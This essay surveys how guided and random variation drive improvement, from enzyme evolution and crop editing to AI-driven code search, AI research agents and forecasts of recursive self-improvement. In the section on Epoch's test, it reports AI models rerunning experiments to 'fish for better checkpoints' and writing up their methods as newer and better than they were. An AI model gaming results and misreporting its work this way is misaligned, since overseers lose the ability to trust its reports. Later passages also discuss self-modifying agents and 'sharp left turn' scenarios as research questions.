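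Experimenters often mix random and chosen changes. *Engineering PHL7 for improved poly(ethylene terephthalate) depolymerization* describes work on an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic. The first round used random mutations. For the second, the researchers pooled the best variants with 11 single changes found by trying many amino acids at five chosen positions. They also made the test harder by heating the enzymes to 75°C for two hours instead of one.

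Commercial projects can run much longer. *Evolving a terminal deoxynucleotidyl transferase for commercial enzymatic DNA synthesis* reports 32 rounds of evolution on one enzyme, which adds letters to a strand of DNA. The researchers targeted every position at least once, combined the changes that helped, and used the best all-round variant as the next parent.

### Shuffling genes that already work

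An experimenter who keeps only the best variant in each round throws away the helpful mutations in the second best. Asexual populations have the same problem when lineages compete, and recombination solves it in both cases.

*Rapid evolution of a protein in vitro by DNA shuffling* (Stemmer, 1994) introduced a way to recombine genes in a test tube. The experimenter cuts a pool of selected mutant genes into random fragments. Fragments from different genes overlap and stick together, and a copying reaction fills in the gaps until full-length genes re-form. If three variants each carry a different helpful mutation, and the mutations are far enough apart, about one reassembled gene in 27 has all three.

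Stemmer tested DNA shuffling on a gene that protects bacteria from antibiotics. After three rounds of shuffling and two of crossing with the original gene to remove unnecessary mutations, the bacteria survived 32,000 times as much of the antibiotic cefotaxime as before. Methods that used mutation without recombination had raised resistance only 16-fold. This comparison does not isolate the effect of recombination, because shuffling also introduces new mutations and the total gain depends on the number of rounds.

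A 1998 experiment by Stemmer's group made a better-matched comparison, using related resistance genes from four species of bacteria. *DNA shuffling of a family of genes from diverse species* reports that one cycle of shuffling gave an eightfold improvement when the researchers evolved each gene separately, and a 270- to 540-fold improvement when they shuffled the four together. The best resulting gene combined eight segments from three of the species.

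The shuffled segments combined at random, without regard to the new antibiotic. But natural selection had already tested every segment in a working enzyme, so a random mixture of them is much less likely to be broken than a gene with the same number of random mutations. Past selection can therefore greatly improve undirected variation, even if nobody understands how the enzyme works.

### Models that choose which proteins to test

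Machine learning can extract similar information from the genes of millions of species. In a 2024 study in *Nature Biotechnology*, Brian Hie and colleagues used language models trained to predict missing amino acids in natural proteins. They used these models to generate changes to seven antibodies, proteins that help the body fight infection by binding to a target. They tested at most 20 variants of each antibody over two rounds. Binding improved by up to sevenfold in four antibodies that were already highly refined and by up to 160-fold in three that were not.

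The models had no information about what the antibodies were supposed to bind. They raised the share of helpful variants mainly by avoiding changes that are rare in natural proteins, many of which would have damaged the antibody. This directs variation less strongly than a gradient, which depends on the task itself.

Other methods do learn about the task. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (2025) describes a search over five positions in an enzyme, with 20 possible amino acids at each, which makes 3.2 million combinations. The researchers wanted the enzyme to catalyze a reaction that it does not catalyze in nature. They tested a first batch of variants and used the results to fit a model that predicted the yield of every untested combination and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next batch contained combinations that looked promising or informative.

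Three rounds of this raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%. The researchers had tested a few hundred variants, about 0.01% of the possible combinations. They chose the five positions because strong epistasis among them makes them hard to optimize by ordinary directed evolution, so the result shows what guidance can do in a difficult case rather than a typical one.

To compare methods fairly, researchers use datasets in which nearly every combination of amino acids at a few positions in a protein has already been measured. Francesca-Zhoufan Li and colleagues simulated directed evolution with and without guidance from a model on 16 such datasets. They reported in 2025 that guidance helped most where ordinary directed evolution did worst. This is consistent with the theory, because if each change helps regardless of the others, choosing the best change one position at a time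 already works well and leaves little for a model to improve.

Better choices about which variants to keep can also give large gains. Sibanda and Nitschke (2025), in *Bioengineering hybrid artificial life*, cite simulations on two of these datasets that changed the search strategy without reading any DNA sequences. The chance of reaching the best possible protein rose by up to 19-fold on one and 7-fold on the other. Better selection may therefore explain some of the gains credited to directed variation.

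### Editing genes in crops

Genome editing lets breeders make a chosen change in DNA instead of waiting for it to arise. The usual tool is adapted from CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. The tool cuts the DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often makes a small error there as it repairs the cut.

Editing genes whose effects are known can change a plant quickly. In 2018, Agustin Zsögön and colleagues reported editing six genes in a wild relative of the tomato. The genes affect the plant's shape and the size, number and nutritional content of its fruit. The edited plants bore ten times as many fruit as the wild plant, and the fruit were three times as large. By contrast, early cereal farmers took at least 2,000 years to breed plants that kept their seeds until harvest.

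The researchers knew which genes to edit because people had bred tomatoes for centuries and geneticists had worked out which mutations had improved the crop. Editing reproduced those changes in a new plant very quickly, but most of them had originally come from undirected mutation and selection.

A trait is much harder to edit when no one knows which genes affect it. Oil content in the Illinois maize depended on about 50 regions of the genome, each of which can contain many genes. A breeder who selects on oil content can improve all these regions at once without identifying any of them. Editing is most useful for traits that depend on a few well-understood genes.

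### Human technology with and without understanding

An engineer can take an engine apart, change ten parts that only work together, and put it back together, whereas an organism has to survive at every stage of its evolution. This gives engineers an advantage over natural selection that does not depend on predicting what will work. Möller, Speck and colleagues (2025), in *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, quote a German zoologist's remark that nature can't put up a sign reading "closed for reconstruction". They also describe the economist W. Brian Arthur's view that radically new technologies come from combining earlier ones rather than from many small changes.

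It is less clear how much ordinary technological progress depends on understanding. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a track. Participants tried to make the wheel go faster by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. Each participant had five attempts, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

The physics is simple but not obvious. Weights closer to the centre make the wheel easier to spin, and a slight imbalance can help it start. The wheels became substantially faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding did not improve. The researchers measured understanding by asking participants to predict which of two wheels would be faster.

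Some participants could also write down a theory for the next person, but this did not speed up progress. Most of the theories covered only one of the two effects. People who received such a theory tended to explore designs that fitted it and learned less about the other effect.

The experiment shows that designs can improve through copying and selection even when people's understanding of them does not. It does not show that the participants' changes were undirected, because they may have had useful hunches that the questions did not detect. François Osiurak and colleagues argued in 2021 that technical reasoning matters, after finding that it predicted how well people did in similar chains. A wheel with four weights is also simple enough to improve by trial and error in five attempts, but nobody could design an aircraft engine that way.

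Direct measurements of how fast culture changes have given conflicting results. In 2012 Charles Perreault compared rates of change in archaeological artefacts with those in animals' bodies and found that technology changed faster, even after accounting for the animals' generation times and for the tendency of rates to look higher over short intervals. In 2020 Ben Lambert and colleagues found that pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars changed at rates comparable to those of many animal populations.

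The two studies covered different kinds of artefacts and different periods, so both results may be right. Neither is good evidence about the speed of improvement, because both measured how fast things change in any direction, as the rates for dog and pig skulls did. A novel in a new style isn't necessarily better, and a pot can become wider because of fashion.

### Language models as a source of mutations

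Since the 1980s, programmers have tried to evolve programs by making random edits and keeping the versions that score best. Most random edits break a program. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose edits that a programmer might make.

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues compared random edits to code with edits proposed by a language model. They took a short program that checks whether a list of four bits contains an odd number of ones, inserted between one and five bugs, and counted how often a single edit fixed them all. As the number of bugs increased, the success rate fell roughly exponentially for random edits and roughly linearly for the language model's.

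One would expect an exponential decline if each repair happened independently by chance. If a random edit has a 1% chance of fixing any one bug, it has a one in 10 billion chance of fixing five at once. The model could fix several bugs together because it could identify the program's purpose. The test favoured the model, since this calculation is a standard exercise and correct versions were probably in its training data.

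Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the idea to open problems. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), the system keeps a population of programs, asks language models for modified versions, scores each one automatically, and uses the best in later requests. The models' parameters do not change. Its discoveries include a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method.

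DeepMind tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time, on matrix multiplication and one geometry problem. Results got worse when the system always restarted from the original program instead of building on its discoveries, when the request contained less background information, and when only a small language model was used. Both accumulated selection and the quality of the proposals therefore contributed, at least on these two kinds of problem.

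The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, used a language model to rewrite the program that directs the model's own coding work. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems it solved on the SWE-bench test rose from 20% to 50%. The system kept an archive of past versions, including mediocre ones, and could return to any of them. When the researchers made it always build on the latest version, it lost most of the gain. When they kept the program that proposed the changes fixed, it still improved, but by less. (Whether such gains in turn speed up later ones is a separate matter.)

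These ablations compare a system with weakened versions of itself, whereas *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares an evolutionary system with two much simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in batches, showing the model a random sample of the previous programs that ran successfully. Neither method gives better programs a higher chance of influencing later ones, so selection happens only at the end.

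AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, so they used a similar open system called ShinkaEvolve. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows four of the nine problems, and higher numbers are better in all of them:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting 26 circles into a square (total radius) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
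| Placing points to avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across the nine problems, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The simple methods were also quicker, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten, because they could run many programs at once.

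This is good evidence that an elaborate evolutionary procedure adds little on many of these problems at a small budget. It is weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve, which probably had far more money and expert advice behind its results and did much better on the last two problems in the table. The comparison also included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and all the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, which are now well behind the best.

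The instructions people gave ShinkaEvolve mattered more than its search method. Its standard instructions for the circle problem contain hints, such as putting circles of different sizes at the corners and edges. It found the best known arrangement in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three runs with minimal instructions.

On another problem, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make the search cover a wider class of mathematical functions. After this change, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

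*ImprovEvolve* (2026) also reports gains from changing what the language model has to write. It builds in a standard technique called basin-hopping, in which a program repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it by small steps. With minor adjustments by people, this matched or beat specialised mathematical optimisers. In both cases, people used their knowledge to choose where to search before any program proposed a change.

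### AI systems as researchers

AI research is a natural test of directed variation, because researchers propose experiments based on what they expect to happen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. The model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and training small language models. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip.

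Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and about every 14 months before that.

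Recent models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results has kept improving at the old pace. Measured against the experts' final scores and ignoring the computing used, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Estimates of the speed of AI research therefore depend heavily on the measure chosen, and the three-month doubling reflects only one of them.

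Jaffe and Sherburn also measured directly how well models predict the results of experiments. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same run, and asked them to predict each score. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of the simplest rule, which predicts the same score as last time, and the smallest errors that random variation in training would allow. So the models' proposals have substantial direction, but the models still need to run most experiments to find out what works.

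*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives contrary evidence. It describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model using its own previous mistakes. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

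Neither method came close to the human method's gain. Sol's achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this. It also seemed to be copied from older methods. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the methods sound newer and more effective than they were. Newer models that already knew about the human method did better, but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also started to rebuild it, but gave up after some bad results.

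The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare models with different human standards. TasteVal compares a model with individual experts who have a fixed problem, a clear score and 40 hours of computing. Epoch's test compares it with a method that became a published paper because it worked. Many human teams try to invent training methods and fail, and Epoch did not give a human team the same task and budget. Its test shows that these models could not reproduce one human success, but it does not measure how often people would have succeeded.

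Other evidence suggests that models do worse when success is harder to measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the main questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

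### When knowledge runs out

A proposer that relies on what is already known tends to suggest variations on it. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the designs that AI systems submitted in TasteVal. Some only tuned a standard recipe, while others combined published components or changed one substantially. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. However, recombining known components was enough to do well on these tasks, and the human experts invented nothing new either. Combinations of published components made up 72% of their submissions.

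Some of the larger gains in AI have come from new methods rather than refinements of existing ones. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* discusses a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In October 2024, a new training algorithm called Muon, which came from original human research, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The post contrasts Muon with an AI system that beat the best human code for one calculation by more than 15%. Experts on that calculation said the AI's strategy was similar to the best human ones "but executed better". Progress could slow if such refinements run low before models can make deeper discoveries.

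Every kind of informed search also depends on its tests. On four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from the models, since researchers often have to work without them. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions.

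A noisy test can mislead a search even when its scores are right on average. Suppose each of 100 designs would answer half of all questions correctly, but random error in the test has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest score will be about 62 or 63%, but the design that earned it is no better than the others. Testing more designs makes this false improvement larger.

Gideoni and colleagues used automated search to design ways for a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. The winning designs scored well during the search, which evaluated each one only three times, but much worse on new problems. All of them did worse than a simple human design in which the model answers each question several times and takes the most common answer. After ten evaluations, ShinkaEvolve was not clearly better or worse than independent sampling.

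The experts in TasteVal were better at avoiding this mistake. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Repeating experiments costs money, so a cheaper or more accurate test can speed up a search as much as better ideas can.

Knowledge can also reduce variety too early. Hartl, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* that a model that learns from successful candidates may keep proposing similar ones and leave better regions unexplored. The participants given a partial theory of the wheel narrowed their search in the same way.

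Hartl and colleagues simulated a problem with two peaks that repeatedly swapped places, so that the best solution became the worst and then the best again. A standard evolution strategy settled near one peak and could not adapt in time when they swapped. Their method trained a model on candidates from earlier generations and used it to propose new ones. It found the higher peak each time because the stored candidates preserved variety that the current population had lost.

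## When improvements add up, multiply or cancel

A process that finds improvements quickly may still progress slowly if the improvements combine badly. Ten gains that each add 5% of the original output raise it by 50%. If each gain instead adds 5% of the current output, the gains multiply and raise it by 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. A hundred such gains would make output 6 times the original if they added, and about 131 times if they multiplied.

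A gain can also make the next one easier to find. A simple growth model covers all three cases:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^k$$

*A* is the level of performance, *c* is the effort that goes into the search, and *k* sets how strongly the current level affects the speed of improvement. The table shows *A* over time if it starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year:

| *k* | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
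|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite |

When *k* is 0, the same amount of improvement arrives every year. When *k* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Gains that multiply together and arrive at a steady rate produce this pattern, even if nobody gets better at finding them. When *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real process can do that, so the formula must fail before then, though possibly not until very late.

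Each doubling takes $2^{1-k}$ times as long as the one before, which is 71% as long when *k* is 1.5 and 141% as long when *k* is 0.5. One can therefore calculate *k* from the timing of doublings, but only if *c* stays constant. A field that doubles its number of researchers every year can improve exponentially even when *k* is 0. To measure *k*, one needs records of performance and of everything that went into the search, such as people, computing and experiments. The value of *k* also depends on the scale used for *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the same history gives a *k* of 1 for *A* and 0 for its logarithm.

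Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply a more detailed version of this model to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They note that *k* has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth has required ever more research. Lenski's *E. coli* are an extreme case. The power law that fits their fitness has the same form as the growth model, with *k* at about −9.5, so bacteria that reach a fitness of 1.5 are improving at about 2% of their original speed.

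### Why helpful mutations help less together

Adaptation in *E. coli* could have slowed because the bacteria had used up the best mutations, or because the same mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. Biologists call the second effect diminishing-returns epistasis, and two groups tested for it in 2011 by combining known helpful mutations in new ways.

Hsin-Hung Chou and colleagues studied four helpful mutations in a bacterium whose growth depended on a newly introduced chemical pathway. Three of the mutations gave a smaller proportional benefit in fitter bacteria. Aisha Khan and colleagues took the first five mutations to spread through one of Lenski's populations and built all 32 combinations. The larger a combination's expected benefit, the further its actual benefit tended to fall short. Interactions involving one of the five mutations showed the opposite pattern.

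Improvements can combine to give much less than the product of their separate effects. *Primary and promiscuous functions coexist during evolutionary innovation* describes three mutations in an enzyme that rearranges bacterial DNA. Separately, they raised its activity 7.6-fold, 5.4-fold and 7.2-fold. If these effects multiplied, the three mutations together would raise it about 300-fold. They raised it about 10-fold, slightly less than one pair of them did without the third.

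Later experiments found the same tendency in many organisms. According to *Epistasis and evolution*, the benefit of a mutation often falls linearly as its carrier's fitness rises, and a microbe's starting fitness is often the best predictor of how fast it will adapt, with less fit microbes adapting faster. Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus*, found diminishing returns when they crossed mould strains that each carried one helpful mutation.

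*Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection* describes a more direct test of the two explanations. The researchers took 464 yeast strains that differed in how well they grew in arsenic and gave each strain mutations already known to help. No strain could have used up these mutations beforehand, but they still helped less in the strains that already grew well. This favours diminishing returns as the explanation, at least for arsenic.

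Fisher's geometric model gives one reason why successive improvements can bring smaller gains. Suppose that an organism is at distance 1 from its optimum, that its fitness falls with the square of the distance, and that each mutation moves it 0.4 in the same direction, starting toward the optimum. The first mutation reduces the squared distance from 1 to 0.36, a gain of 0.64. The second reduces it to 0.04, a gain of 0.32. The third moves the organism past the optimum to the same distance on the other side, so it gains nothing, and a fourth would reduce fitness.

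Overshooting cannot be the whole explanation, because harmful mutations also do more harm in fitter organisms. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* shows that both patterns can arise when a trait depends on a great many interactions between genes. A fit organism has an unusually good set of interactions, so almost any mutation disrupts useful interactions. *Patterns of Fitness and Gene Expression Epistasis Generated by Beneficial Mutations* still describes the causes as unclear.

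Diminishing returns are common but not universal. The effects of the genes for oil in the Illinois maize were nearly additive, and *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* cites several pairs of helpful mutations that worked better together than expected. That study also followed the effects of 91 gene disruptions in yeast through at least 8,000 generations of evolution. On average, the disruptions became more harmful in one environment, while their average effect did not change in the other.

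### Paths that selection cannot take

A mutation can be helpful or harmful depending on which other mutations an organism has, which biologists call sign epistasis. Suppose fitness is 1.00 without mutations A and B, 0.97 with only A, 1.02 with only B, and 1.10 with both. A population can gain B and then A, but selection will usually remove A if it arises first. If B were also harmful without A, selection would usually remove whichever mutation arose first, and the population could reach the better combination only by luck.

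In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations that together make bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations could arise in 120 orders. In 102 of them, at least one step failed to raise resistance, so selection could follow only 18.

Two changes that each help alone can also be harmful together. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* describes yeast that evolved with little glucose. Helpful mutations in two genes involved in taking up glucose arose several times, but never in the same lineage, because cells with both were less fit than cells with either one alone. A lineage with one of the mutations was on a separate fitness peak and could not move to the other peak without first losing fitness.

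### The NanoGPT speedrun

Machine learning has a public record of improvements built on one another in the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced the Muon training algorithm. Contestants compete to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 chips. The first program took 45 minutes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). That June, the time was 77.34 seconds, according to an announcement on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), which made the program about 35 times as fast as the first.

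The 77 records up to March made training 31 times as fast, so each raised the speed by an average of about 4.6%. If the same percentages had added instead of multiplying, training would have become only about 4.5 times as fast. The changes combined this well partly because contestants test each one on top of all the earlier ones, so a change that doesn't combine well never becomes a record. The contest shows that people can find 77 changes that work together, but it is little evidence of how two changes would combine if different people found them separately.

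The record time fell from 45 minutes to about 3 by January 2025 and barely moved until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It then halved in about eight months. The early contestants could draw on published methods, and only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Even so, METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to imported methods, 3.0-fold to adapted ones and 1.6-fold to inventions.

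Most of the 31-fold speed-up, about 21-fold, came from changes that METR classified as shallow or moderately difficult. One contributor made training 30% faster by switching to a newly released software tool. An AI agent discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

Several early changes were still in the program in mid-2025, including a better way of encoding the order of tokens, extra connections that let information skip layers, and Muon. Muon has lasted best outside the contest, since the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect some of the other changes to work in larger models.

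The remaining gains may also be getting harder to find. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents working on a related track, where contestants can change little except the training algorithm and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

### Algorithmic progress and scale

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly three times every year.

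In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with and without particular innovations to find out where those gains came from. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, but the measured improvement with all the innovations in place was 7.9-fold.

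The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and this gain grew with the amount of computing used. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017, the researchers estimated a 77-fold gain. Most of the other innovations gave about the same benefit at every scale the researchers tested.

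Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Innovations that help more at larger scale made up 88% of the logarithm of that gain. The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation, since their largest network had 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, much of the gain that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from applying two old ones, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, with ever more computing.

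It also means there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Some transformers use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In a series of ever larger models of this kind, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM of matching performance grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

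Newer estimates vary just as widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, uses the speedrun to estimate gains of about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026 with model size and data held fixed. Including better data raises this to about 2.2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year that covers every stage of development.

### Why separate gains may not combine

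Two improvements may remove the same waste. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, 40 of which go on unnecessary calculations. Two methods each eliminate those 40 hours, so either one makes training 1.67 times as fast. Using both is still only 1.67 times as fast, not the 2.8 times that multiplying the speedups would give, because the first method leaves nothing for the second to remove.

Gains can also combine better than multiplication predicts. If the run instead has two 50-hour stages, halving either one saves 25 hours and makes the run 1.33 times as fast. Halving both makes it twice as fast, not just 1.78 times (1.33 × 1.33), because the hours saved add up to 50. So a developer who has tested each change separately still has to test them together.

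Epistasis is so important in evolution partly because a lineage of bacteria has to build on the genome it already has, including any early mutation that blocks a better combination. Developers of neural networks can avoid this restriction by discarding all of a model's parameters and training a new model with the improved program. Every speedrun record starts from random parameters, so each new model is trained with methods from earlier records but keeps none of their trained parameters. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 could likewise use Muon without any parameters from the speedrun.

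Developers can also combine methods from rival teams, which gives them an advantage like that of recombination, but they have to pay for the training again. The methods can still interfere with each other or stop helping at a different scale.

### What METR's doubling times show

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025.

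A fall in doubling time from 185 days to about 110 over roughly six doublings would imply that *k* is about 1.1 if the effort going into AI had stayed constant, but that effort grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed the faster pace to rising spending on reinforcement learning, and predicted that it would slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of all computing. The doubling times therefore show that models are improving faster, but not that earlier improvements are the reason.

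METR's time horizon trend seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so how fast the time horizon doubles depends partly on how long it already is.

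The trend also comes mostly from work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also designed new evaluations of AI in METR's latest tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

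Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback more directly. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually gives 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because research inputs and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points. Each point has recently made AI researchers about 9% more productive, so a 1% increase in research effort leads to a further increase of about 0.6%. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, the further increase would have to be at least 1%, which would require each point to raise productivity by about 15%. They stress that these figures are very rough and that the effect of each point has been growing.

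Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave stronger evidence that the feedback matters. According to the summary by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone had multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7, and now expect AI systems that could replace all of a company's researchers to arrive in 2027.

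This does not establish that *k* is above 1. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if every 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, the total gain is 2.5%. Feedback too weak to sustain itself could therefore eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 is within that range, but we would also expect it on the way to a much larger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

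### Bottlenecks

Speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 90% of a job becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90% becomes instantaneous, the job can't be more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Cattle breeders face the same kind of limit, because a calf has to grow up before it can breed, however quickly they can judge it from its DNA.

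In AI research, models may soon write code almost instantly, but experiments still have to run on a limited number of chips. The limit is less rigid than the formula implies, because researchers can run smaller experiments, choose them better, or use AI to speed up whatever part of the work is now slowest.

Some parts can improve only up to a limit, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already using 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. They expect AI to produce spurts of growth, in which progress accelerates while AI improves one part of the process and slows when another part becomes the bottleneck.

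How much the supply of chips matters is still unclear. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that better software alone could not cause runaway growth if experiments have to get bigger in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they do. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are a reason to take this limit seriously, because if most algorithmic gains appear only with more computing power, holding computing power fixed would remove much of the progress that the feedback depends on.

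### Whether human culture is a precedent

Some people cite human abilities as evidence that progress can suddenly speed up, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond what it was trained on, as human abilities did. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) tries to refute a version of this argument. In that version, natural selection produced brains that learned far faster than genes could change, and gradient training may likewise produce a system that improves itself much faster than training improves it.

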